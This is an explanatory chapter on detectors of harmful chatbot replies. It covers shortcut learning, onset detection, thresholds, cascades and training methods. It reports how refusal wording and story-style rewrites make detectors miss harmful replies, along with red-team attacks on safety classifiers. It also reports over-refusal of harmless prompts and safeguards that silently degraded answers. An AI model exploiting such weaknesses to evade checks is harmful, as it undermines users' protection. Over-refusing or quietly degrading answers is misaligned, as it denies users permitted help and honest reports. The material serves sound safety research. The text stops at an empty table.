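Lenin and colleagues built a second training set to correct the detector's mistakes:

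1. They collected errors from their own development data and from six public benchmarks, and compared each one with their written rules. Of 3,107 benchmark errors by an intermediate version, 66.6% were real mistakes. In most of the others, the benchmark's label was wrong or followed a different policy.
2. They sorted the real mistakes into types. Some flags came before the reply had any content, and others were reactions to innocent words, such as "crack" for a pastry. The detector also missed subtle advice on everyday crimes and replies that refused at first but then complied.
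3. Language models wrote new replies of each type in matched pairs, for a total of 52,761 acceptable replies and 53,282 bad ones.
4. A separate judge checked both labels in each pair. The team also screened out copies and near-copies of the 12,347 benchmark replies.

Of the new bad replies, 51.2% opened with acceptable text, such as a caveat or a refusal. The generator wrote the opening and the harmful continuation as separate pieces, so the team knew exactly where the harm began.

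#### Why each acceptable reply needs a bad partner

In an earlier attempt, the team relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as acceptable without adding matching bad replies. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 percentage points, because the detector had begun to treat whole subjects as safe.

The attempt replaced one false cue with another. If all the new examples about lock-picking are acceptable, the easiest rule for the detector to learn is that lock-picking is an acceptable subject. Pairing each acceptable example with a similarly worded bad one prevents this, because the subject no longer predicts the label.

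#### Why both replies need the same generator

In another attempt, different language models wrote the acceptable and bad replies in each pair. After training on these pairs, the detector handled 88% of the test pairs correctly, up from 13.9%. But its average F1 on the six benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points on a scale of 100.

Every language model has stylistic patterns, such as openings it tends to repeat or frequent use of lists. If one model writes all the acceptable replies and another writes all the bad ones, a detector can learn to recognise which model wrote a reply. It then does well on test pairs with the same difference in style, but the training doesn't improve its performance on replies from other sources.

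Lenin and colleagues attribute only part of the gap between the two results to the generators. Another likely reason is that the test pairs all involve harm that begins partway through a reply. If such replies are rare in the benchmarks, even a real improvement on them would barely change the benchmark score. Whatever the cause, the failed attempt is a good reason not to trust high accuracy on pairs until the detector also improves on replies from other sources.

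In the final corrective set, the same generator wrote both replies in a pair. Anthropic used a similar procedure for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), where a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote both harmful and harmless replies to each prompt.

Many training sets don't control for which model wrote each reply. For HaloGuard's first set, models with normal safety training wrote the refusals and cautious answers, and models with weaker safety training wrote the harmful replies. Using several models of each type makes any one model's style less useful as a clue, but the two groups may still differ. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar split, with base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, writing unsafe replies that ordinary chat models rarely produce. For ExpGuard, Choi and colleagues had Mistral write compliant replies and Gemma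 3 write the refusals. These detectors may therefore be recognising the writer, and to rule that out, their developers would need a test in which the same models write both kinds of reply.

#### Averaging two detectors

The team then fine-tuned a copy of the first detector on the corrective replies. The copy was good at matched pairs but worse on the benchmarks, with an F1 of 69.1 in one early trial, compared with 72.8 for the original. Its scores fell in a narrower range, so no single threshold separated good replies from bad ones as well as before. Retraining from scratch on both sets gave an F1 of 70.7.

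The released detector is the average of the two. Each of its internal numbers, or weights, is halfway between the corresponding numbers in the original and the corrected copy:

$$\theta_{\text{released}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{\text{corrected}}$$

Averaging the two models can work because the copy started from the original, so they are still similar enough to combine. Averaging them restored the spread of the scores and kept part of the correction.

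The part it lost could matter in practice. In another early trial, the averaged detector had an F1 of 81.0 on the benchmarks and caught 47.6% of the harm that began partway through a reply. The corrected copy alone had a lower F1, 76.3, but caught 72.6% of that harm. Lenin and colleagues used equal weights, but they suggest giving the corrected copy more weight if catching harm early matters more than overall F1. That would better suit a chatbot that often goes wrong halfway through an answer.

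### Results of the repair

The table compares the original detector with the released one on the six English benchmarks.

| Measure | Original | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 72.8 | 83.6 |
| Precision | 74.0% | 84.1% |
| Recall | 69.8% | 80.5% |
| False positive rate | 23.0% | 14.3% |
| Number of false positives | 1,465 | 912 |

F1 rose most on XSTest, from 68.0 to 85.4, and on WildGuardTest, from 58.9 to 71.9. Both consist mostly of safe replies, many to prompts that sound harmful, so a detector that judges the prompt should do badly on them and improve when it starts to use the reply.

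However, the gain on WildGuardTest came entirely from fewer false alarms, which fell from 14.1% to 4.9% of acceptable replies. The released detector missed 30.1% of the harmful replies, slightly more than the original's 28.7%. On Aegis 2.0, it instead missed far fewer harmful replies (7.9%, down from 23.9%), but still wrongly flagged 27% of the acceptable ones.

The headline figures warrant caution for two reasons. Lenin and colleagues work for Astroware, which makes the detector. They also used errors on these same benchmarks to decide which corrective replies to generate. Screening out copies prevents the detector from memorising test replies, but the detector still gets extra practice on the kinds of reply each benchmark contains.

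The team also chose the two thresholds that gave the best result on the benchmarks. To check how much this helped, they chose thresholds on half of each benchmark and tested them on the other half, which gave an average F1 of 83.3. The choice of thresholds therefore made little difference. But this check can't remove the influence of the corrective replies, because the errors that prompted them came from both halves. A benchmark not used during development would be a fairer test.

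It is also unclear how much of the shortcut remains. Lenin and colleagues do not report the released detector's accuracy on matched pairs. A low score would show that averaging had brought the problem back, but a high score would not rule it out, because the test pairs came from the same process as the corrective replies.

Results for the multilingual version suggest that the corrective replies do more than reduce reliance on the prompt. On a test in 17 languages, a similar repair raised F1 from 64.9 to 83.1. Missed harmful replies fell from 1,531 to 360, while false positives fell only from 1,999 to 1,482. If the repair only stopped false alarms caused by the prompt, false positives should have fallen more than missed harmful replies. Much of the gain may come from extra training on known errors, since the team again generated replies from the detector's failures on the test.

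### Finding where harm begins

HaloGuard's corrective replies have exact onsets because the team generated them in two pieces. If the pieces join awkwardly, though, a detector could learn to spot the join instead of the harm. The method also works only for new replies, so for the first training set, a judge model had to quote the earliest harmful passage, and a program then located the quotation in the reply. When two judges disagreed, the team left the reply out of the loss.

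The developers of Qwen3Guard-Stream, the version of Qwen3Guard that scores each token, estimate the onset from what is likely to come next:

1. They cut a bad reply off after each token in turn.
2. Several language models continue the text from each cut.
3. Another version of Qwen3Guard judges the completed replies. If at least 85% are unsafe or controversial, the token before the cut becomes a candidate.
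4. A larger model judges the text up to that token, without guessing what follows.
5. The first token that passes both checks is the onset.

Step 4 is needed because a continuation can be harmful even when the text before it isn't. Suppose a user asks for help with a burglary and the reply begins, "To open the safe, you would first". If nine out of ten continuations explain how to break in, the opening passes the 85% test. But the opening contains nothing harmful, and without step 4 its label would reflect the user's request. The method can be applied to any existing bad reply, though generating and judging several continuations for every token takes a lot of computation.

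Qwen's developers tested the detector on 813 replies in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence. The detector's first flag was in that sentence in nearly 86% of the replies. People marked sentences rather than tokens because annotators seldom agreed on the exact token.

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark the harmful tokens in 300 replies. They found that the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream model and SCM-7B, both trained with token labels, tended to intervene before anything harmful had appeared.

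Both results can be true. If harm usually starts in the first sentence, a detector that flags replies almost immediately will often pick the right sentence by luck. Fang and colleagues chose replies whose harmful passages were easy to locate, which may have made early flags easier to notice. They were also testing competitors to their own detector. They attribute the early flags to isolated keywords, but the HaloGuard results suggest that the prompt could be part of the cause.

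#### Training without token labels

SingProbe gives each token the label of the whole reply instead of marking where the bad content begins. The loss gives more weight to tokens that the detector currently scores as risky. A harmless opening to a bad reply therefore counts for little, while the tokens in an acceptable reply that wrongly look dangerous count the most. The scores are uninformative at the start of training, so the weights begin nearly equal and diverge later.

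The team also built a test, SingStreamBench, that includes refusals of harmful requests as well as harmless openings followed by harmless continuations. On its 210 manually checked examples, a randomly chosen bad token scored higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one 91.8% of the time with equal weights and 96.0% of the time with SingProbe's method, using the same data and underlying model. The team's reproduction of a weighting method from Anthropic reached 95.3%. Treating every token of a bad reply as equally bad seems to harm a detector, though the exact choice of weights matters less.

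#### Predicting harm before it appears

Some researchers don't consider a flag before the onset a mistake. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the output classifier predicts at every token whether the complete reply will be harmful. The detector in *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) also forecasts harm, by estimating how harmful the likely continuations of an unfinished reply would be.

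A detector that forecasts harm well can stop a reply before the user sees anything dangerous, whereas one trained to flag where harm begins can't act until the first harmful words appear. But at the start of a reply, the forecast is based almost entirely on the prompt. The detector may correctly predict that most replies to a prompt will be harmful and still stop one that would have been a refusal.

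When to stop a reply depends on which mistake is worse. For instructions that could help someone kill many people, it makes sense to stop a reply that will probably become harmful. For most other subjects, waiting for harm to appear in the reply is fairer to users.

### Other false cues

A detector that uses the reply can still rely on the wrong part of it, such as refusal wording. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined WildGuardMix, a widely used training set that contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". A detector trained on this set can therefore learn that refusal wording means safety, although a reply can refuse in one sentence and comply in the next.

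Feng and colleagues tested nine detectors and found that such wording could make many of them pass harmful replies they had flagged before. The effect was strongest in detectors trained on WildGuardMix or a similarly unbalanced set, and generally stronger in small models than in large ones. It was much weaker in two detectors trained on Aegis2.0 or data derived from it. Aegis2.0 includes 5,200 generated safe replies that do more than refuse, for example by explaining a danger or offering other help. The detectors differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that these varied replies weakened the effect.

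Lenin and colleagues had a similar problem with an earlier model and responded by training on bad replies that begin with a refusal. This addresses the cause more directly than adding varied safe replies, because refusals then appear in both safe and bad replies.

#### Sensitive words

Vocabulary can mislead a model in the same way. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) paired each of 150 harmful prompts with a harmless one written to keep its sensitive words. A language model with standard safety training resisted 98.67% of the harmful prompts but also refused 94.67% of the harmless ones. The experiment tested a chatbot's refusals, not a separate detector, but a detector trained on similar examples could also learn to associate sensitive words with harm.

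Pairing a harmful example with a harmless one teaches a detector to ignore a misleading word only if both examples contain it. Qwen3Guard's developers paired a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake, so that the model would not treat "make" as a sign of danger. That pair does not stop a detector from flagging every mention of a bomb, because only the harmful question contains the word.

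SingProbe pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic, which removes vocabulary as a cue. But a model prepared to produce harmful text wrote the harmful prompts, and a safety-trained model wrote the harmless ones, so the detector may be able to tell them apart by writing style instead.

#### Changes in style

The clearest evidence that style affects verdicts comes from experiments that rewrite a reply without changing how harmful it is. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 replies as bullet points, as news reports and as stories. A human annotator labeled the new versions almost exactly the same as the originals.

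The table shows the share of harmful replies that each detector missed.

| Detector | Original replies | Bullet points | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Stories were the hardest to classify, but Llama Guard 3 missed no more harmful replies when they were told as stories than in their original form. Its false positive rate rose slightly, from 12% to 18%. Each percentage in the table is based on only 50 harmful replies, so small changes mean little, but the HarmBench classifier missed 12 more replies when they were told as stories.

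Style can also distort the labels when language models do the labelling. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 general-purpose models pairs of replies that were identical except that one began with an apology, and had them choose the safer reply or declare a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always chose the reply with the apology. Command R more often chose the one without it, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

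The bias was much smaller when the models compared replies from two different chatbots. Adding apologies to one chatbot's replies changed its win rate by at most 15 percentage points. These are older models, and comparing two replies is a different task from labelling one. Still, a developer who checks matched pairs with a judge model should also test whether its verdict changes when only the style does. Using several judges may not be enough, because Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that even their best panels were still sensitive to superficial wording.

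## Putting the detector into a running dialogue system

In the basic setup, the chatbot proposes a reply and the detector scores it. If the score is below a threshold, the system sends the reply to the user. Otherwise, it sends a substitute. In 2020, Xu and colleagues built such a system around the first version of BlenderBot. Their detector checked the user's message as well as the reply, and the system sent a substitute if either was flagged. The substitute then became part of the context, so the chatbot could respond sensibly to the user's next message.

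### What can follow a flag

The simplest substitute for a harmful reply is a fixed sentence. Xu and colleagues used an apology that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say." Their alternative was to change the subject to one drawn at random from 1,087 harmless topics. When a user described going to the park to steal people's things, the system suggested talking about Cheetos. Both methods replace a harmful reply with a mildly uncooperative one. That is worthwhile in small talk, but either substitute would be a bad reply to a user who has just described chest pains.

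The application can also ask the chatbot for another reply. This suits accidental faults such as contradictions, where the next attempt may be fine. It works less well when most replies to a prompt would be bad, because each new attempt is another chance for a bad reply to get past the detector. Re-ranking with the DECODE detector had the same problem. Limiting the chatbot to two or three attempts, and sending a fixed sentence if the detector rejects them all, keeps that risk small.

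A corrected reply preserves more of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite unsafe replies, but it did not remove all of the harm, only most of it, so a rewritten reply needs its own check. Human review is usually more careful, but it is always slower. A person can approve an email before it goes out, but few users of a live chat would wait for approval. Lenin and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing replies that the application has allowed to finish. This is too late to help the user who received the reply, but it gives the developer labels for real replies.

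#### The *Recipes for Safety* experiments

Xu and colleagues tested their filters on 180 contexts from conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke a chatbot. Three people judged whether each system's reply was safe. In a separate test, people compared ordinary conversations with two chatbots and chose the one they would rather talk to at length. With every filter in the table, the system changed the subject after a flag.

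| System | Safe replies when provoked | People who preferred it to unfiltered BlenderBot | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot without a filter | 55.0% | – | – |
| With the Build it Break it Fix it classifier | 78.2% | 55% | 4.9% |
| With a newer safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| With a classifier also trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
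| With a detector of sensitive topics | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| With the last two combined | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |

Only the 37% for the topic detector differs significantly from an even split. Xu and colleagues conclude that a filter can make a chatbot much safer without making it less engaging. The safety gain is large, but the evidence on engagement is weaker. The classifier trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue changed the subject in 0.3% of ordinary replies, so most of the people comparing conversations never saw it intervene. Their preferences show that a filter that rarely intervenes does little damage, but they provide almost no evidence of how users feel about the interventions themselves.

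The safety figures are also hard to interpret, because the filters could act on the user's message alone and the test conversations were full of offensive messages. A filter that changed the subject whenever the user was offensive would have scored well without recognising any bad replies.

The experiments compared the two substitutes only in versions of BlenderBot that Xu and colleagues had trained to produce them without a filter. When compared with the original BlenderBot, the version that apologised was preferred by 40% of people, significantly less than half, and the version that changed the subject by 46%, which was not significantly different from half.

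### Precision when bad replies are rare

Let $\pi$ be the prevalence of bad replies, $r$ the detector's recall and $f$ its false positive rate. Bad replies that the detector flags make up a share $\pi r$ of all replies, and acceptable ones that it flags make up $(1-\pi)f$. Precision is therefore

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

HaloGuard 2.0 had a recall of 93.6% and a false positive rate of 5.4% on XSTest, one of its six English benchmarks. The table shows what those rates would mean for a million replies.

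| Prevalence | Bad replies | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5% (as in XSTest) | 175,000 | 163,800 | 11,200 | 44,550 | 79% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,360 | 640 | 53,460 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 936 | 64 | 53,946 | 1.7% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. Precision falls sharply because bad replies become scarce while the number of acceptable replies, and so of false alarms, hardly changes. At 0.1% prevalence, the detector raises 58 false alarms for each bad reply it catches. For half of its flags to be right, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or roughly one in 1,000 acceptable replies.

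XSTest is one of this detector's better results. The detector's rates across all six benchmarks would give a precision of only about 5% at 1% prevalence. But benchmarks contain many replies close to the boundary between acceptable and bad, and a detector should be less likely to wrongly flag an answer about spreadsheets than one about explosives. The false positive rate may therefore be far lower in ordinary use, but a developer can find out only by labelling a sample of the application's own traffic.

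### Choosing the threshold

A developer who can say how bad each kind of error is can calculate a threshold. Suppose a miss costs $C_m$, a false alarm costs $C_f$, and a reply has probability $p$ of being bad. Sending it costs $pC_m$ on average, and blocking it costs $(1-p)C_f$. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If the two errors are equally serious, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, it is 0.05.

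The formula requires the probability that a reply is bad in real use, but a training set rich in bad replies inflates scores, just as class weighting does. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of bad and acceptable replies gives a reply a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1 that it is bad. If only 1% of replies in real use are bad, the odds are 99 times lower, at 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%.

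When bad replies are rarer, a miss also has to be more serious to justify a low threshold. Suppose raising the threshold would cut recall from 93.6% to 70% and the false positive rate from 5.4% to 0.5%. At 1% prevalence, the higher threshold lets through 2,360 more bad replies per million and avoids 48,510 false alarms, so the lower threshold is worth keeping only if one miss is worse than about 21 false alarms. At 0.1% prevalence, one miss would have to be worse than about 207 false alarms.

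In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) weighted error rates to set thresholds for detecting prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They gave the false positive rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and the share of missed attacks a weight of 5. Because the weights apply to rates rather than single errors, a missed attack counts about 100 times as much as a false alarm on an ordinary prompt if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack. The false positive rate on harmless questions about computer security got a weight of only 2, because the team was willing to block some of those questions.

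Anthropic instead first chose a refusal rate it was willing to accept. In the second version of *Constitutional Classifiers*, the team set thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. This is easy to do without labels because almost all conversations in such a collection are harmless. It limits false alarms but doesn't measure how often the classifiers miss harmful content, which the team tested separately by paying people to attack the system.

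### A cheap check before a stronger one

Developers can improve precision by having a second, stronger detector recheck whatever the first one flags. Suppose the second detector flags 95% of the bad replies it receives and 5% of the acceptable ones. In the example with 1% prevalence, the first detector sends on 62,820 of the million replies. The second flags 8,892 bad replies and 2,673 acceptable ones, so precision rises from 15% to 77%, while recall falls from 93.6% to 88.9%. At 0.1% prevalence, precision rises from 1.7% to 25%. The 5% may be optimistic, because different detectors often flag the same acceptable replies by mistake.

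This arrangement, called a *cascade*, lets the first detector use a low threshold, since its false alarms take some computation but do not reach the user. The second detector cannot catch bad replies that the first one misses, because it never receives them.

Cascades also save money. In Anthropic's first cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much to run as the strong one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore cost about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the strong classifier on all traffic. The cheap classifier accounted for most of that cost, so the team replaced it with a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the chatbot's hidden states and costs almost nothing to run. The strong stage combined a probe with a separate classifier. The resulting system was over 40 times cheaper than the single large classifier the team started with, though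 part of the saving came from more efficient models. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation, compared with about 23% for the first version.

In a trial on live traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Its false positive rate therefore can't have been much above 0.05%, about a hundredth of the 5.4% in the example. But it detects only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and very few ordinary conversations come near those subjects. A general detector of harmful replies has to classify many more borderline cases.

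Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on their probe's score. A prompt with a very low score passes, one with a very high score counts as an attack, and a language model decides the cases in between. The probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has since drawn on these results to put similar probes into its public Gemini products.

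#### Delay

A filter that checks only complete replies can make a chatbot feel slow. At 40 tokens a second, a 500-token reply takes 12.5 seconds to write, and the user sees nothing until the filter has checked it. This delay is the main practical reason to score a reply as the chatbot writes it.

Lenin and colleagues measured how quickly HaloGuard 2.0 scores tokens on one graphics processor. Scoring the next token in 64 conversations at once took 23.7 milliseconds. They divide this by 64 and report 0.37 milliseconds per token, which is the right figure for estimating computing costs. Each conversation still waits the full 23.7 milliseconds, because all 64 are scored in the same step. Since the detector can score one token while the chatbot writes the next, it would slow down only a chatbot that writes more than about 42 tokens a second.

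If the detector stops a reply midway, the user has already seen the first harmful words. For the most dangerous subjects, Lenin and colleagues recommend buffering a short stretch of text before displaying it. At 40 tokens a second, a 20-token buffer delays the start of the reply by half a second.

### Making false alarms less costly

How much a false alarm bothers the user depends partly on what replaces the blocked reply. Zheng and Hu (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people evaluate different ways of handling a request that a chatbot should not fully answer. Giving general information without usable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, but the nine chatbots they examined rarely did this unprompted. *As an AI language model, I cannot* found that people also perceived outright refusals significantly differently depending on whether the wording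 was brief, factual, diverting or opinionated. A fixed sentence is therefore a poor choice for a filter that raises many false alarms, but the chatbot or another model has to write a partial answer for each prompt, and that answer must then be checked.

Anthropic currently handles a declined request by passing it to a different model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six Claude models with classifiers that can decline a request. When this happens, the developer's application receives a normal response, marked as a refusal and labelled with the policy area. The application can usually get an answer by sending the same request to another Claude model. Anthropic's own products switch models automatically by default. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users can turn this off, and the conversation then pauses so that they can edit the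 message or send it to a less capable model themselves.

A less capable model should have less expertise that could be dangerous. If the flag was a false alarm, the user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. This lowers $C_f$, which justifies a lower threshold than refusing would.

However, users need to know about the switch. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards reduced the quality of some answers about developing advanced language models without telling users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the backlash from researchers, who could no longer trust that a poor answer reflected the model's real ability. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible After Apology* (2026) reports that Anthropic soon apologised and began to show users when a flagged request went to Claude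 Opus 4.8.

Visible false alarms are still annoying. Understanding AI gives "What is protein?" as an example of how strict the filters were at launch. Some of this strictness was deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a safety margin in which the classifier blocks content that is very likely harmless but close to the boundary. It reports that an update made the classifier block far fewer harmless biology requests. Wrongly blocked users can also lose money, because Anthropic charges for some refused requests, including those its biology classifier stops before any output. It charges for them to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive.

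### Training the chatbot on the bad replies

Developers can also use the same collection to train the chatbot not to produce bad replies, instead of training a detector to catch them. Deleting bad replies from the chatbot's training data is not enough because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a model trained without any examples of abuse won't learn how to answer it and may copy the user's words.

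#### Baked-in safety

As an alternative they called "baked-in" safety, Xu and colleagues replaced some of the replies in the training conversations. Wherever their classifier flagged a reply or the message before it, they substituted a reply that changed the subject. BlenderBot learned from the altered conversations when to change the subject, so it no longer needed the classifier during conversations with users.

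On the 180 provoking contexts, people judged 75.6% of the trained BlenderBot's replies safe, compared with 55.0% for the original and 87.2% for the original with the same classifier as a filter. Training therefore gave almost two thirds of the improvement that the filter gave. This is the most useful comparison of the two approaches because the underlying chatbot, the classifier and the test were the same, and people judged the replies.

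Ajayi, Negi and colleagues (2024), in *Using Information Retrieval Techniques to Automatically Repurpose Existing Dialogue Datasets*, tried to make the replacements more relevant. For each unsafe reply in DiaSafety, they searched the collection's safe replies for the one that best suited the user's message, then trained a chatbot on the resulting dialogues. The classifier that separated safe from unsafe replies was only 75% accurate, so some of the "safe" replacements were probably unsafe.

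#### The CRINGE loss

The methods above teach a chatbot what to write instead of a bad reply. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, train on the bad replies themselves. Good replies get the usual cross-entropy loss, $L_{CE}$. For each token of a bad reply, the method picks an alternative from the tokens that the model itself considers most likely at that point, and penalises the model if the bad token scores higher:

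$$L_{Cr} = \ln\left(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\right), \qquad L = L_{CE} + \alpha L_{Cr}$$

Here $s^-$ is the model's raw score for the bad token, $s^+$ is its score for the alternative, and $\alpha$ sets how much the bad replies count. The penalty is 2.13 when the bad token scores 2 higher than the alternative and 0.13 when it scores 2 lower, at which point lowering its score further barely reduces the penalty.

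After a first round of training, the chatbot writes new replies, a classifier labels them as good or bad, and training continues with the labeled replies added to the data. The table compares this method with re-ranking, in which a separate classifier picks the best of the chatbot's candidate replies.

| Method | Safe replies to toxic messages | Replies without contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 59.4% | 79.3% |
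| Re-ranking with a classifier | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 96.5% |

Training's apparently easy win here comes from a comparison that favours it in two ways. First, in the repeated version, the chatbot trained on new replies labelled by the same classifier that judged the final safety test, although Adolphs and colleagues also ran a safety check with Perspective API, which supported their conclusion. Second, re-ranking is a weak kind of filter because it has to send one of the candidates even if all of them are bad, whereas Xu and colleagues' filter could change the subject.

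#### Adversarial DPO

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same context, making the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. *Adversarial DPO* (Kim and Lee, 2024) adds a third, deliberately toxic reply. Kim and Lee first fine-tuned Llama 2 on data that included 8,000 Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations ending in an unsafe reply, each with a special marker, so that the model would write toxic replies when it saw the marker. They then trained the model, without the marker, to avoid the replies it would have written with it.

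Let $w$ be the preferred reply, $l$ the rejected one and $t$ the toxic one. $P$ is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, $P_{ref}$ is the probability from a frozen copy, and $P_{tox}$ is the probability from the frozen copy with the marker. The loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{P(w)}{P_{ref}(w)} - \ln\frac{P(l)}{P_{ref}(l)}\right] + \gamma\left[\ln\frac{P(w)}{P_{tox}(w)} - \ln\frac{P(t)}{P_{tox}(t)}\right]\right)$$

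where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first bracket is ordinary DPO, and the second rewards the model for preferring the good reply to the toxic one. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of each.

| Training | Toxic when provoked | Evasive when provoked | Evasive in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without toxic replies | 4.7% | 35.1% | 9.4% |
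| The same, then DPO | 0.1% | 56.0% | 23.7% |
| Fine-tuning with toxic replies, then DPO | 0.2% | 41.5% | 10.9% |
| Fine-tuning with toxic replies, then adversarial DPO | 1.2% | 33.9% | 2.7% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because both models started from the same fine-tuning. Adversarial DPO made the chatbot much less evasive but slightly more toxic: about nine of its 772 replies to provocation were toxic, instead of one or two. GPT-4 judged the replies and agreed only moderately well with people (an F1 of 0.78 on 300 replies). The results suggest that showing a chatbot clearly bad replies mainly helps it learn to be safe without dodging the question.

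### Why many systems use both

A separate detector is easier to change than a chatbot trained to avoid bad replies. Developers can quickly adjust its threshold, replace it without retraining the chatbot, and use it with several chatbots. Its scores also give them a record of what it blocked, which training the chatbot doesn't provide.

Unlike a filter, training the chatbot itself adds no delay or computation when the chatbot is in use, and it can teach the chatbot to give a suitable answer where a filter often has only a stock sentence. Training is also harder to remove. Xu and colleagues note that anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the filter that came with it.

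Safety training alone can fail badly against determined attackers. In Anthropic's tests of the original *Constitutional Classifiers*, a Claude model with ordinary safety training blocked only 14% of a set of advanced attacks, and adding the classifiers raised this to over 95%. These attacks were much harder to block than ordinary misuse, but a filter for weapons information has to withstand attacks like them.

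Using both methods can also let fewer bad replies through than using either alone. Suppose training cuts bad replies from 1% to 0.1%, and the filter misses 6.4% of those that remain. Out of a million replies, 64 bad ones would reach users, compared with 640 with the filter alone and 1,000 with training alone. The real number would probably be higher than 64, because the bad replies that remain after training may be the subtle ones that detectors also miss. This is especially likely if the classifier used as the filter also labelled the chatbot's training data.

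But the same filter's precision falls as the chatbot improves, from 15% to 1.7% in this example. Developers should therefore respond to improvements in the chatbot by raising the filter's threshold or restricting the filter to subjects where a single miss could do great harm.

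## Testing detectors and finding where they fail

Most developers test a detector on a random part of their own labelled data, so the test replies come from the same chatbots and kinds of prompt as the training replies, and the same annotators labelled both. Such a test can't measure the effect of a *distribution shift*, a difference between the replies a detector was trained on and those it is used on.

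### Holding out whole sources

A harder test is to leave entire datasets out of training. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, gathered 32,460 prompts, conversations and records of AI agents from nine public datasets and relabelled them under a single policy. They then fine-tuned existing guard models on seven of the datasets and tested them on unused items from those seven and on the other two.

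| Guard model | Accuracy, familiar sources | Accuracy, new sources | F1, familiar sources | F1, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88.2% | 84.8% | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 88.6% | 83.9% | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 89.2% | 83.1% | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 89.0% | 81.5% | 0.91 | 0.37 |

The four models score almost the same on familiar sources but differ widely on new ones. Some of the drop in F1 occurs because unsafe items were rarer in the new sources. The published figures imply that more than half of the familiar test items were unsafe, but less than a quarter of the new ones. They also imply that the larger Qwen3Guard found at most about 35% of the unsafe items in the new sources, so much of the drop reflects worse detection. Both new sources consist mainly of prompts, and the drop might be different for replies.

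If every test reply comes from a chatbot that also wrote training replies, the detector may do well by recognising that chatbot's habits. Developers can check for this by using all the replies from one or two chatbots only for testing. Matched pairs are another check, but only if the same chatbot wrote both replies in a pair, as Lenin and colleagues learned from their failed attempt.

A test should also include ordinary traffic, with bad replies as rare as they are in real use. In *Eagle*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2024) searched 731,753 messages from English ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. GPT-3.5 flagged 4,060 messages as unethical, and GPT-4 confirmed 2,317 of those, or 0.3% of all the messages. The true share may be higher, because nobody rechecked the messages that GPT-3.5 had passed. Still, 0.3% is far below the share of bad replies in any of the main benchmarks.

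A report should give misses and false alarms separately. HaloGuard 2.0 has almost the same F1 score (out of 100) on two benchmarks, 83.5 on Aegis 2.0 and 83.0 on BeaverTails, but its error rates differ. On Aegis 2.0 it wrongly flags 27% of acceptable replies and misses 8% of bad ones, compared with 18% and 19% on BeaverTails. That difference would matter a great deal to a developer choosing a detector to catch dangerous advice.

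### The main reply benchmarks

Most comparisons of guard models use some or all of six public test sets. The sizes and unsafe shares below come from Lenin and colleagues. The last column is the F1 a detector would get by flagging every reply.

| Benchmark | Who produced the replies | Who labelled them | Replies | Unsafe | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
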